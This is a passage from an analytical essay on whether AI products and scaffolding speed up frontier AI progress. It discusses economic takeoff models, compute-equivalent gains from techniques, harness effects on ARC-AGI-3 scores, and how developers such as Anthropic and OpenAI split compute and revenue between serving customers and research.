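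GATE overshoots real investment by so much that we can't use it to estimate the effect of an extra dollar of product revenue. It also leaves out two of the main ways a product could help fund frontier AI. Its planner already knows what AI will be worth, so it doesn't need a successful product as proof, and it controls the whole world's output, so it doesn't need revenue before it can spend. In a review of GATE, Golub points out that the planner isn't meant to represent a market.

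The version with uncertainty comes closer. The planner considers it equally likely that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and that it can do all of them. Once an AI model passes 30%, the planner rules out the first possibility and invests more in response to this evidence of what AI can do. In GATE, the evidence appears as soon as the model is trained, but in reality someone often has to build a product before anyone knows whether the model can do the job.

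### How long a head start lasts

GATE's equation for software research has a consequence for the clawback. If *S* is the efficiency of software and *I* is yearly spending on software research, then, leaving aside an upper limit on efficiency,

growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ.

Here θ is a constant. A positive φ means improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The size of λ determines how much extra spending helps. At λ = 0.5, doubling spending makes software improve 1.4 times as fast.

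Suppose someone discovers today what the field would otherwise have found in a month, and that research spending doubles every year regardless of software progress. If λ is 0.5, researchers two years from now will make any given set of improvements twice as fast as they would with today's spending, so the one-month lead will have shrunk to half a month. That is a clawback of 0.5, for any φ. If spending instead depends only on how good the software is, spending also rises a month earlier, and the lead stays at one month.

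Product revenue grows as the software gets better, which moves the world towards the second case. Christiano's 0.5 is therefore easier to believe if most of the growth in research spending would have happened anyway.

### When investors wake up

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) covers the period from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn doing them, to when it can automate all of them. Like GATE, it has a loop in which better AI automates more tasks and so has more economic impact, which raises investment, which makes AI better (summarized in a set of slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*).

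Davidson expects investment to jump when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies "wake up" to the possibility that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. He thinks this will happen at the latest when AI actually adds that much, and probably much earlier because of impressive demonstrations. The effective computing power in the largest training run then grows at the sum of three rates. The table compares his guesses for these rates with those in Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra.

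| Yearly growth in | Bio Anchors, at first | Davidson, just after the wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 28% | 97% |
| Computing power per dollar | 28% | about 25% |
| Software efficiency | 28% | 31% |
| Total | 84% | about 153% |

These are continuous rates, so 97% means multiplying by 2.6 in a year. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective computing power. That increase takes 11 years at the Bio Anchors rates, or 15 once growth in spending has slowed to 3%. At the rates just after the wake-up, it takes about six years, if those rates last that long. Without the surge in investment, the transition therefore takes roughly twice as long, not counting any help AI gives to research.

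He calls his numbers wild guesses. The 97% combines 22% growth in the world's supply of chips with 75% growth in the share used for the largest training run. For the 22%, he looked at industries that had expanded as fast as they could. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew by 20–45% a year, and TSMC's revenue by 14–29%. Munitions makers could refit existing factories, which is much harder with advanced chips. He would be surprised if the chip supply grew by less than 10% or more than 40%.

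The share of the world's computing power that goes to the largest training run can rise much faster, because a developer only has to buy or divert existing chips. Davidson imagines one company buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a model with 100 times as much computing power as any before. This is a hardware overhang in the training sense. In 2022 he estimated that the largest run could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before its share reached a realistic maximum. He expected this room for growth to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's computing power grew about fivefold.

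In Davidson's model, a product could have a large effect if it brought forward the "wake-up", the point when investors become convinced of AI's potential. A contract-review tool is unlikely to do that, but something like ChatGPT might. Investors only need to be convinced once, however, and investment has already grown a lot. Davidson put the whole market for AI chips at about $20 billion, and by 2025 a single project had commitments of $500 billion. Much of the wake-up has plausibly happened, which would leave a new product less room to bring it forward than one had in 2022.

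### Chips built for games

Graphics chips are probably the best-known case of an unrelated product speeding up AI. Nvidia and its rivals developed them for video games, which need the same simple calculation for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also takes many simple calculations that can run at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its chips for other purposes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming cards in about six days. In a leading competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

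People who bought graphics cards in 2005 had no reason to think about neural networks, but they helped fund the development of chips later used to train them. This is the effect in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, delayed by years. It also looks like a case of negative clawback.

The case is also evidence for a hardware overhang. Most AI researchers had neglected neural networks while chips kept getting faster and cheaper, and developers scaled the networks up quickly once they were shown to work. Davidson roughly estimates that the share of AI chips used in a single training run grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He expects slower growth after the wake-up because he thinks the engineering has become harder. This long neglect followed by a rush fits the argument for using up overhangs early. But the rush began with training runs on a couple of gaming cards, so developers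 who already fill data centres can't repeat it on that scale.

It's much harder to say how long deep learning would have taken without games. Scientists and film studios also wanted fast parallel chips and might have paid for them a few years later, or might have been too small a market. People also cite graphics chips as a precedent because of what came afterwards. Sound cards sold to the same gamers but did nothing comparable for AI, and nobody cites them. Estimating how often products speed up a distant field would require a list of products that includes those that had no such effect.

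An AI contract-review product can also affect frontier AI more directly than video games did, because part of a law firm's subscription goes to a company that trains frontier models. Gamers' money went to chipmakers and game studios. The contract-review product can therefore have an effect within a year or two, in addition to any later effect from its demand for chips.

### Growth after large advances

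In a forum comment replying to Christiano, a researcher at AI Impacts described the group's attempt to check many technologies for the slowdown Christiano expects. The group compared two simple models of progress. In the first, the underlying trend depends only on the date, and actual results vary randomly around it. A big advance is a chance result above the trend, so later results fall back to the trend and all the time gained is lost. In the second, advances of random size arrive at random times and each builds on the last, so a big advance permanently brings every later milestone forward.

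In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to change the percentage rate of improvement afterwards. That favours the second picture, in which the clawback is zero. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, the group did no rigorous statistics, and it had chosen the two pictures partly because they were easy to check.

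A check like this could easily miss a real slowdown. With φ at 1 in GATE's equation, a 10% jump in software efficiency lowers later growth by about 9%, for example from 40% a year to 36%, which would be hard to see in a small set of uneven records. Steady percentage growth also doesn't rule out a clawback. If spending is rising for outside reasons, a fixed percentage lead amounts to fewer and fewer months, even though the advance hasn't slowed later progress.

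The researcher thought a third picture was closest to the truth, in which advances come from a limited stock, so each one leaves fewer for later. The group was modelling progress that wasn't slowing down, so it hadn't tested this picture. Technologies near the point where growth begins to level off might behave differently. Despite the result, the researcher's best guess was still that faster AI progress now leads to slower progress later.

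## Experiments on how much more an existing model can do

Researchers can partly measure how much room for software improvement remains by giving an existing model better tools, a new scaffold or more computing time per task. If its score on a set of tasks rises from 30% to 60%, the old set-up left at least 30 percentage points of possible performance unused. Some experiments also allow a little post-training.

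The measured improvement depends heavily on the old scaffold. If it discards information the model needs, almost any replacement will look impressive. A new scaffold that makes 100 attempts at each problem may also score higher just because of the extra attempts, so a careful experiment gives the old scaffold a similar amount of inference compute.

The people who build a scaffold can also put their own understanding of the test into it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes an engineer who inspects the failures on each new task and redesigns the harness to fix them. The engineer has transferred what they learned to the system by hand, but the system hasn't become any better at adapting. A law firm won't care about this difference if its contracts are reviewed correctly, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know what the model could do on a task that no engineer has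 prepared for.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise from 30% to 60% on one test is hard to compare with a rise from 80% to 85% on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a four-step calculation to convert such improvements into a common unit, the extra computing power a developer would need in training to get the same result.

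1. Measure the score of a model trained with computing power *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computing power *C*′ at which a model without the improvement would reach that higher score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Google trained every size of its language model PaLM on the same amount of text, so the computing power used in training was proportional to the model's size. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version's results on school maths problems more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 540/62, or 9.

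Where no pair of models matches so neatly, Davidson and colleagues assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. In one experiment, researchers trained a checker to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times as much computing power had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. The gain was therefore

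200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

For another maths technique, the same kind of calculation gives a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues think some of these figures are implausibly high and suspect the logarithmic assumption is the cause. A very large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test, so even a modest improvement looks equivalent to a huge amount of training.

Their estimates from 2023 include the following. The inference column compares the cost of running the model with and without the technique.

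| Technique | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | School maths | About 9 | None | Up to 10× |
| Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT, a model with a web browser | Long-form questions | About 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
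| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80× |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | School maths | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would. It ran no new experiments, and the papers it drew on may have used tests that favoured each technique. The gains were also narrow. Toolformer, for example, did no better at translation even though it could call a translation system. More training tends to help with everything, so a technique that matches nine times the computing power on school maths doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with that much more.

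The costs are more directly relevant to integration. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000, which a company selling contract-review software could easily afford. They point out that far more people can therefore extend what a frontier model can do than can train one.

Extra inference can also substitute for training. A 300-million-parameter version of DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, given a million attempts at each problem, beat a 9-billion-parameter version given 1,000. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much computing power to train.

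If the computing power used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, a ninefold gain equals about 19 months of growth (12 × log 9 / log 4). On that assumption, chain-of-thought prompting would have brought that level of school maths forward by about 19 months, and other abilities by less or not at all. It wouldn't necessarily have changed the date of the next training run.

### One model in two harnesses

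ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that untrained people could solve every game, while the best model at the benchmark's release scored 0.5%. The scoring compares a model's number of actions on each level with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

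In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only what it writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

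| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

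The usual comparison, 62.7% for the Standard harness against 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, uses the best run from each. At equal reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter leads by 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. It also cost less throughout, so extra spending can't explain its advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

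OpenAI had found the likely cause about five weeks earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth of what it had been.

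The squared scoring exaggerates this kind of gain. If Sol had finished the same levels both times, using about 40% fewer actions would have tripled its score. But better memory also let it finish levels it had failed before. In one game, Sol solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Most of the capability behind the 36 points was probably already in use, so they are closer to a measure of an adoption gap than of Astra's software overhang. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use both. A software company that still calls the models through OpenAI's older interface could get a large improvement by switching, without anyone discovering anything new.

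François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal.

The Standard harness is still the better guide for comparing one model with the next. Sol scored 7.8% in it and Astra scored 62.7% about two months later, so the newer model was much better even without its company's memory features. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap that reflected both a better model and a better harness. TNW acknowledged making this comparison in its own coverage.

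### Harnesses that add a strategy

Some harnesses give the model a problem-solving strategy as well as helping it remember. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the games well enough, and that carefully engineered strategies don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

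Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a more general strategy in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official harness.

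Even a fraction of that improvement on unfamiliar games would be a large software overhang, because the model's weights didn't change. But there are good reasons to discount the number. Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves, and ARC Prize didn't verify it. They used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and anyone can study them. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Schema's other result, 98.98%, came from running Claude Opus 4.8 and then giving the games it did worse on to Claude Fable 5, so it doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

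*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tries to separate the effect of a better harness from that of extra inference. It uses Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, on the same 25 public games. In the control runs, the agent keeps refining its play inside a fixed harness. In the other runs, the agent can also revise the harness as it goes. One version lets it revise only its memory, while a fuller one also lets it revise its skills, its tools and the small programs that run automatically at set points. The paper reports clear benefits from letting the harness change. Because the control agents could also keep trying, this is better evidence than a comparison with a single bare attempt, though the games are still public.

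The changes in those runs happen without an engineer rewriting the harness between games. If that works outside games, a model could do some of the work that integration companies now do by hand. A company that spends six months on a scaffold might then deliver the improvement only slightly sooner, because a customer's own model could have built something similar in an afternoon.

### METR's scaffolds and commercial coding agents

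METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, has tested several times whether commercial scaffolds are far ahead in coding, the field where companies have put the most effort into scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with METR's own default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds an advisor that the system consults before each action. METR tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, each in its own developer's product and in a METR scaffold. Neither product gave its model a longer time horizon than the METR scaffold did. A critic of METR's tasks, who wrote *You're gonna need a bigger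 boat benchmark, METR*, had missed the comparison and called its result "really surprising".

The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with this. A harness that loses the model's earlier reasoning seriously hurts performance, and fixing that helps a lot. But once a harness keeps the information the model needs and provides suitable tools, further engineering may add little on tasks the model has been trained for.

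A commercial coding agent also has to show a programmer what it changed, ask permission before doing something risky, and fit into the tools the programmer already uses. METR's tests don't measure any of that, but customers pay for it. Similarly, the contract reviewer could become much more popular by displaying its findings more clearly, with no change in what the model can do. That would bring in revenue without using up any software overhang, so any acceleration from the revenue would come without the later slowdown that Christiano expects from finding software improvements early.

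### Whether the gains last

One defence of building products on existing models is that techniques for a weak model become useless on a stronger one. The history of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test made of static puzzles, seems to support this. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a scaffold by Jeremy Berman that scored 29.4% with Grok 4 by generating written instructions for each puzzle and improving them over many rounds. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Poetiq's scaffold scored 54% with Gemini 3 Pro at $30 a puzzle, while Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

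So a newer model soon beat older ones that had elaborate help. This doesn't show what Poetiq's scaffold would add to GPT-5.6, though a score of 92.5% leaves little room for improvement. The models may also have improved for reasons specific to the test. ARC Prize thinks developers have trained on similar puzzles, intentionally or not. For instance, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the code wasn't in the prompt.

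A cleaner test is to repeat an old technique on newer models. Davidson and colleagues did this for chain-of-thought prompting, using published results, and found smaller gains than in the original experiments. The newer models may have learned to reason in steps during training, so asking them to do it made less difference. Model size is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because larger models usually gained more in the original experiments.

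ARC Prize describes a larger example of this. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a technique that outside researchers applied to a finished model. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually built it into o1, a model trained to reason before answering. ARC Prize expects the most general harness ideas to also move into the developers' own harnesses and then into their models.

When a developer builds a technique into a model, engineers no longer need to add it by hand, but the technique has improved the frontier. The defence of integration mostly overlooks this. That defence works for techniques that compensate for a weakness training would have removed anyway, because their only lasting effect is the money they earned. But if the developer learned a technique from outsiders and built it into a model, the outsiders sped up frontier progress by however long the developer would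 have taken to find it alone. For chain-of-thought, Christiano thought that delay was short and Conjecture thought it was long.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these happened. Schema makes a model write down the rules of a game. Astra did something close to this without being told to, filling its notes with shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for each game.

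OpenAI might have trained Astra on methods like Schema's, or the habit might have come from stronger reasoning in general. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 5 was already translating the games into algebraic notation in July 2026. Zeng and colleagues published their results around the same time, so Anthropic probably didn't get the idea from them.

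The gains from memory features have lasted better. Retained reasoning and compaction together added 25 percentage points to Sol's score and then 36 to Astra's. The two tests used different games, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the benefit didn't disappear when the model improved. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* suggests this is because a harness can supply tools, lasting memory and coordination between several model calls, which changes to the model's weights don't provide by themselves.

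The contract reviewer's instruction to run the model again and check every citation may become unnecessary once models check their own work. Its database of a law firm's past contracts will still be useful, because general models aren't trained on them. The database keeps the product valuable for longer but contributes less to frontier progress, since an AI developer can't build another company's private documents into its next model.

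### The 2025 dispute over how much is left

In 2025, researchers and others on an AI safety forum argued about how large the software overhang was. One side thought people consistently underestimate it. They said that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still helped enormously, and that coding tools like Claude Code and Cursor existed because scaffolds made models much better. They were worried mainly about safety testing, because a finding that a model is harmless is reassuring only if the testers can bring out its abilities about as well as the engineers who will work on it for years afterwards.

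A researcher on the other side guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. He thought reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the capability that was easy to reach, at least on the kinds of tasks developers train for. To estimate how much remained on messier tasks, he suggested assuming, to be cautious, that with enough effort a model could do as well on them as it does on the kinds developers train for.

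He also considered spending far more on inference, up to a human worker's wages or beyond. He thought this might show people what models would be able to do 6 to 12 months later, though the price would make it somewhat impractical. He didn't expect a lot of room for improvement, because GPT-5 was already fairly expensive at its high reasoning setting, and he thought this was probably not a terrible use of computing power. A critic replied that this didn't follow, because a reasonable way of spending money can still be far from the best one.

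In the argument about scaffolds, one participant noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, with a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line. The comparison figure was 74%, so better scaffolding could account for only a fairly small difference. He added that METR had worked hard on its scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. He was more open to a large overhang in post-training, because reasoning models had shown that there used to be one.

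Others thought that how much more an existing model could do depended on the field. Anthropic made a lot of money from coding and had put much more work into it than into operating a web browser or running a business. When it let a Claude model manage a small shop, it attributed many of the model's mistakes to missing scaffolding, such as business tools that were easier to use. A sceptic replied that using a computer through its screen is harder for these models than writing code, so more mistakes there don't prove that the models have more unused ability.

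The 2026 results partly support both sides. METR's comparison supports the view that scaffolds had little left to add in coding. Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the view that outsiders can badly underestimate a model on unfamiliar tasks, since changing two settings nearly tripled its score on the games with no other change to the model. If this pattern holds more widely, the largest software overhangs are in fields where developers have done little training and few companies have built products. A firm that enters such a field would use up more of the overhang than one that makes another coding assistant.

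The estimate of 6 to 12 months is how much earlier someone could see a given level of capability by spending more on an existing model. It doesn't show that the next model would arrive any sooner. The experiments on scaffolds have the same limit, because they only measure how well the system performs.

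## Where the computing power and the money go

How soon the next frontier model arrives depends partly on how much computing power its developer can put into research, and products affect that amount in two opposite ways. Every question a lawyer asks the contract reviewer takes up chips that could have run an experiment, and every subscription brings in money that can buy more chips. (Research here includes training runs as well as the experiments that lead up to them.)

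### A budget for one product

Suppose several companies sell legal software that runs on the same developer's model. For each dollar they pay the developer,

- *c* dollars go on the chips that answer the lawyers' questions, so the margin on inference is 1 − *c*,
- *a* dollars go on marketing and on fees to cloud companies that resell the model,
- the developer spends a share *s* of what is left on computing power for research, and
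- investors who are impressed by the revenue add *k* dollars, which also go into computing power for research.

For each dollar of revenue, research therefore gains

*g* = *s*(1 − *c* − *a*) + *k*.

If the developer could get chips immediately, the product would help research whenever *g* was above zero, because the customers also pay for the chips that serve them. But new chips take *L* years to arrive. In the worst case for research, every chip that serves the lawyers has to come from the researchers until then. Research loses *c* a year for *L* years and gains *g* a year afterwards, so it has made up the loss

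*L* × (1 + *c*/*g*)

years after the product starts. A higher margin, more reinvestment or more outside capital shortens this time. A longer wait for chips lengthens it in proportion.

Most of the numbers come from the prospectus (Form S-1) that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), serving customers took 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, and marketing and partner fees took another 19 cents. Computing power for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion, about 55% of what remained. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so *L* is about 1.25 years.

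Without outside capital, legal software that brings Anthropic $100 million a year would take $15 million worth of chips a year away from research for 15 months, or about $19 million in total. It would then add $36 million a year to research, which would break even about 21 months after the start.

OpenAI had a much thinner margin in 2025. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Revenue was about $13 billion, and TechSpot puts the cost of revenue at $7.5 billion, probably mostly for inference. The table assumes that OpenAI had no selling costs, reinvested the same 55% and waited the same 15 months.

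| Case | *c* | *g* | Months until research is back to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, no outside capital | 0.15 | 0.36 | 21 |
| OpenAI, 2025, no outside capital | 0.58 | 0.23 | 53 |
| OpenAI, 2025, $1 of outside capital per dollar of revenue | 0.58 | 1.23 | 22 |

The last row's dollar of outside capital per dollar of revenue is close to what OpenAI actually received. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, including salaries, but had only about $5.5 billion of revenue left after the cost of serving its customers. Investors covered the other $13.7 billion, a little over a dollar for each dollar of revenue. It isn't clear how much of that they provided because of the revenue, since some of them would have invested in the technology anyway.

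Counting in dollars makes the later gain look better than it is. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold every year. If its research budget grows at that rate, a dollar's worth of chips taken away today is four times as large a share of the budget as a dollar's worth added in a year. With this weighting, a product with steady revenue makes up the loss only if

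4^*L* < 1 + *g*/*c*.

The right-hand side is 3.4 for Anthropic, so the new chips have to arrive within about ten and a half months. If they take 15 months, research never fully recovers.

A developer can shorten the wait by ordering chips early, if it foresees the demand, or by renting them at short notice for a higher price. If rented chips cost twice as much, for example, serving the lawyers would take 30 cents of each dollar, and research would still gain 28 cents from the first day. Demand therefore displaces research mainly when it is unexpected and there are no spare chips to rent.

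### How developers divide their chips

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference. It started from newspaper reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion, and combined research with training because OpenAI hasn't explained where it draws the line between them. The reported numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They probably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

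A leak suggests the inference figure is too low. Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, reports that OpenAI spent $547 million on inference in the first quarter of 2024 and $748 million in the second. If the other two quarters only matched the second, the year's total was about $2.8 billion.

Newer figures come from three sources. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, breaks down what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, according to the leaked accounts. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports, which relied on the company's own projections in December. The prospectus covers the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

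| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Press reports on investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.1 billion | 36% | Payments to Microsoft, leaked accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press reports on projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | At most 44% | Prospectus |
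| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 27% | Prospectus |

The last two rows show shares of Anthropic's whole computing bill, which also includes free access to Claude. The payments to Microsoft may include its cut of OpenAI's revenue as well as the cost of chips, which would make the 36% too high. With Zitron's inference figure, OpenAI's serving share for 2024 would also be 36%, so the apparent rise from 2024 to 2025 may not be real.

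In every row, more went to research and training than to serving customers. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, yet the share of its computing bill that went to serving customers fell. That part of the bill a little more than doubled, while the part for research grew about fivefold. If serving customers were crowding out research, the research share should have fallen. This doesn't show that customers caused the growth in research, because Anthropic had also raised a lot of money from investors.

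Only a small part of the research budget goes to the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on these runs in 2024, a tenth of its $5 billion research budget. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. When serving customers takes chips away from research, it is therefore more likely to delay experiments than these training runs, though fewer experiments could still make the next model worse or later.

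### When customers and researchers want the same chips

Anthropic was short of chips for most of 2026. Its customers faced stricter usage limits and more outages in the spring, and some businesses moved to competitors, according to Tech Brew (2026). During the same half-year, Anthropic kept about two thirds of its computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude. It runs its chips as a single pool and hasn't disclosed how it divides them, so we can't tell whether its researchers were also short of chips.

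Anthropic relieved some of the shortage by renting a rival's chips. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then doubled the five-hour usage limits on several Claude Code plans. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, the price is $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

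This is probably the clearest case of customers taking chips that a frontier developer could have used for training, though the customers were another developer's. It is hard to say whether the deal slowed Grok 5, because SpaceX chose to rent the chips out and may not have had a good use for them. The deal had grown by the time Anthropic filed its own prospectus, which describes payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives.

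Kommersant (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI closed side projects such as the video app Sora while it concentrated on its coding agent Codex. The closures could have freed chips for research, or only for serving the programmers who use Codex.

Training and serving models might compete less directly if they ran on different hardware, but developers have good reason to want the newest chips for both. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company trains its best models on premium hardware and serves large numbers of users on cheaper infrastructure. That cheaper infrastructure may contain the same top chips, however, because the newest ones often cost the least per answer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin chip, for example, can do some inference work for a tenth of its predecessor's cost per token.

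When a developer is already turning customers away, a new contract-review product mostly displaces another product whose users would have paid about as much. The developer's revenue and the number of chips it uses to serve customers hardly change, so it has about as much money and computing power for research as before.

### Who pays

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. These figures come from its amended prospectus, and quarterly figures in prospectuses are usually unaudited.

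Customers now pay nearly all of Anthropic's running costs. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It raised $65 billion in May, about $1.40 for each dollar of its yearly revenue at the time. Most of that money stayed in the bank. If it had gone into chips, *k* would be very large. The Anthropic example is therefore close to what happened, even though it leaves out outside capital.

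Investors may matter more to Anthropic from 2027 because of the computing power it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic is offering about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

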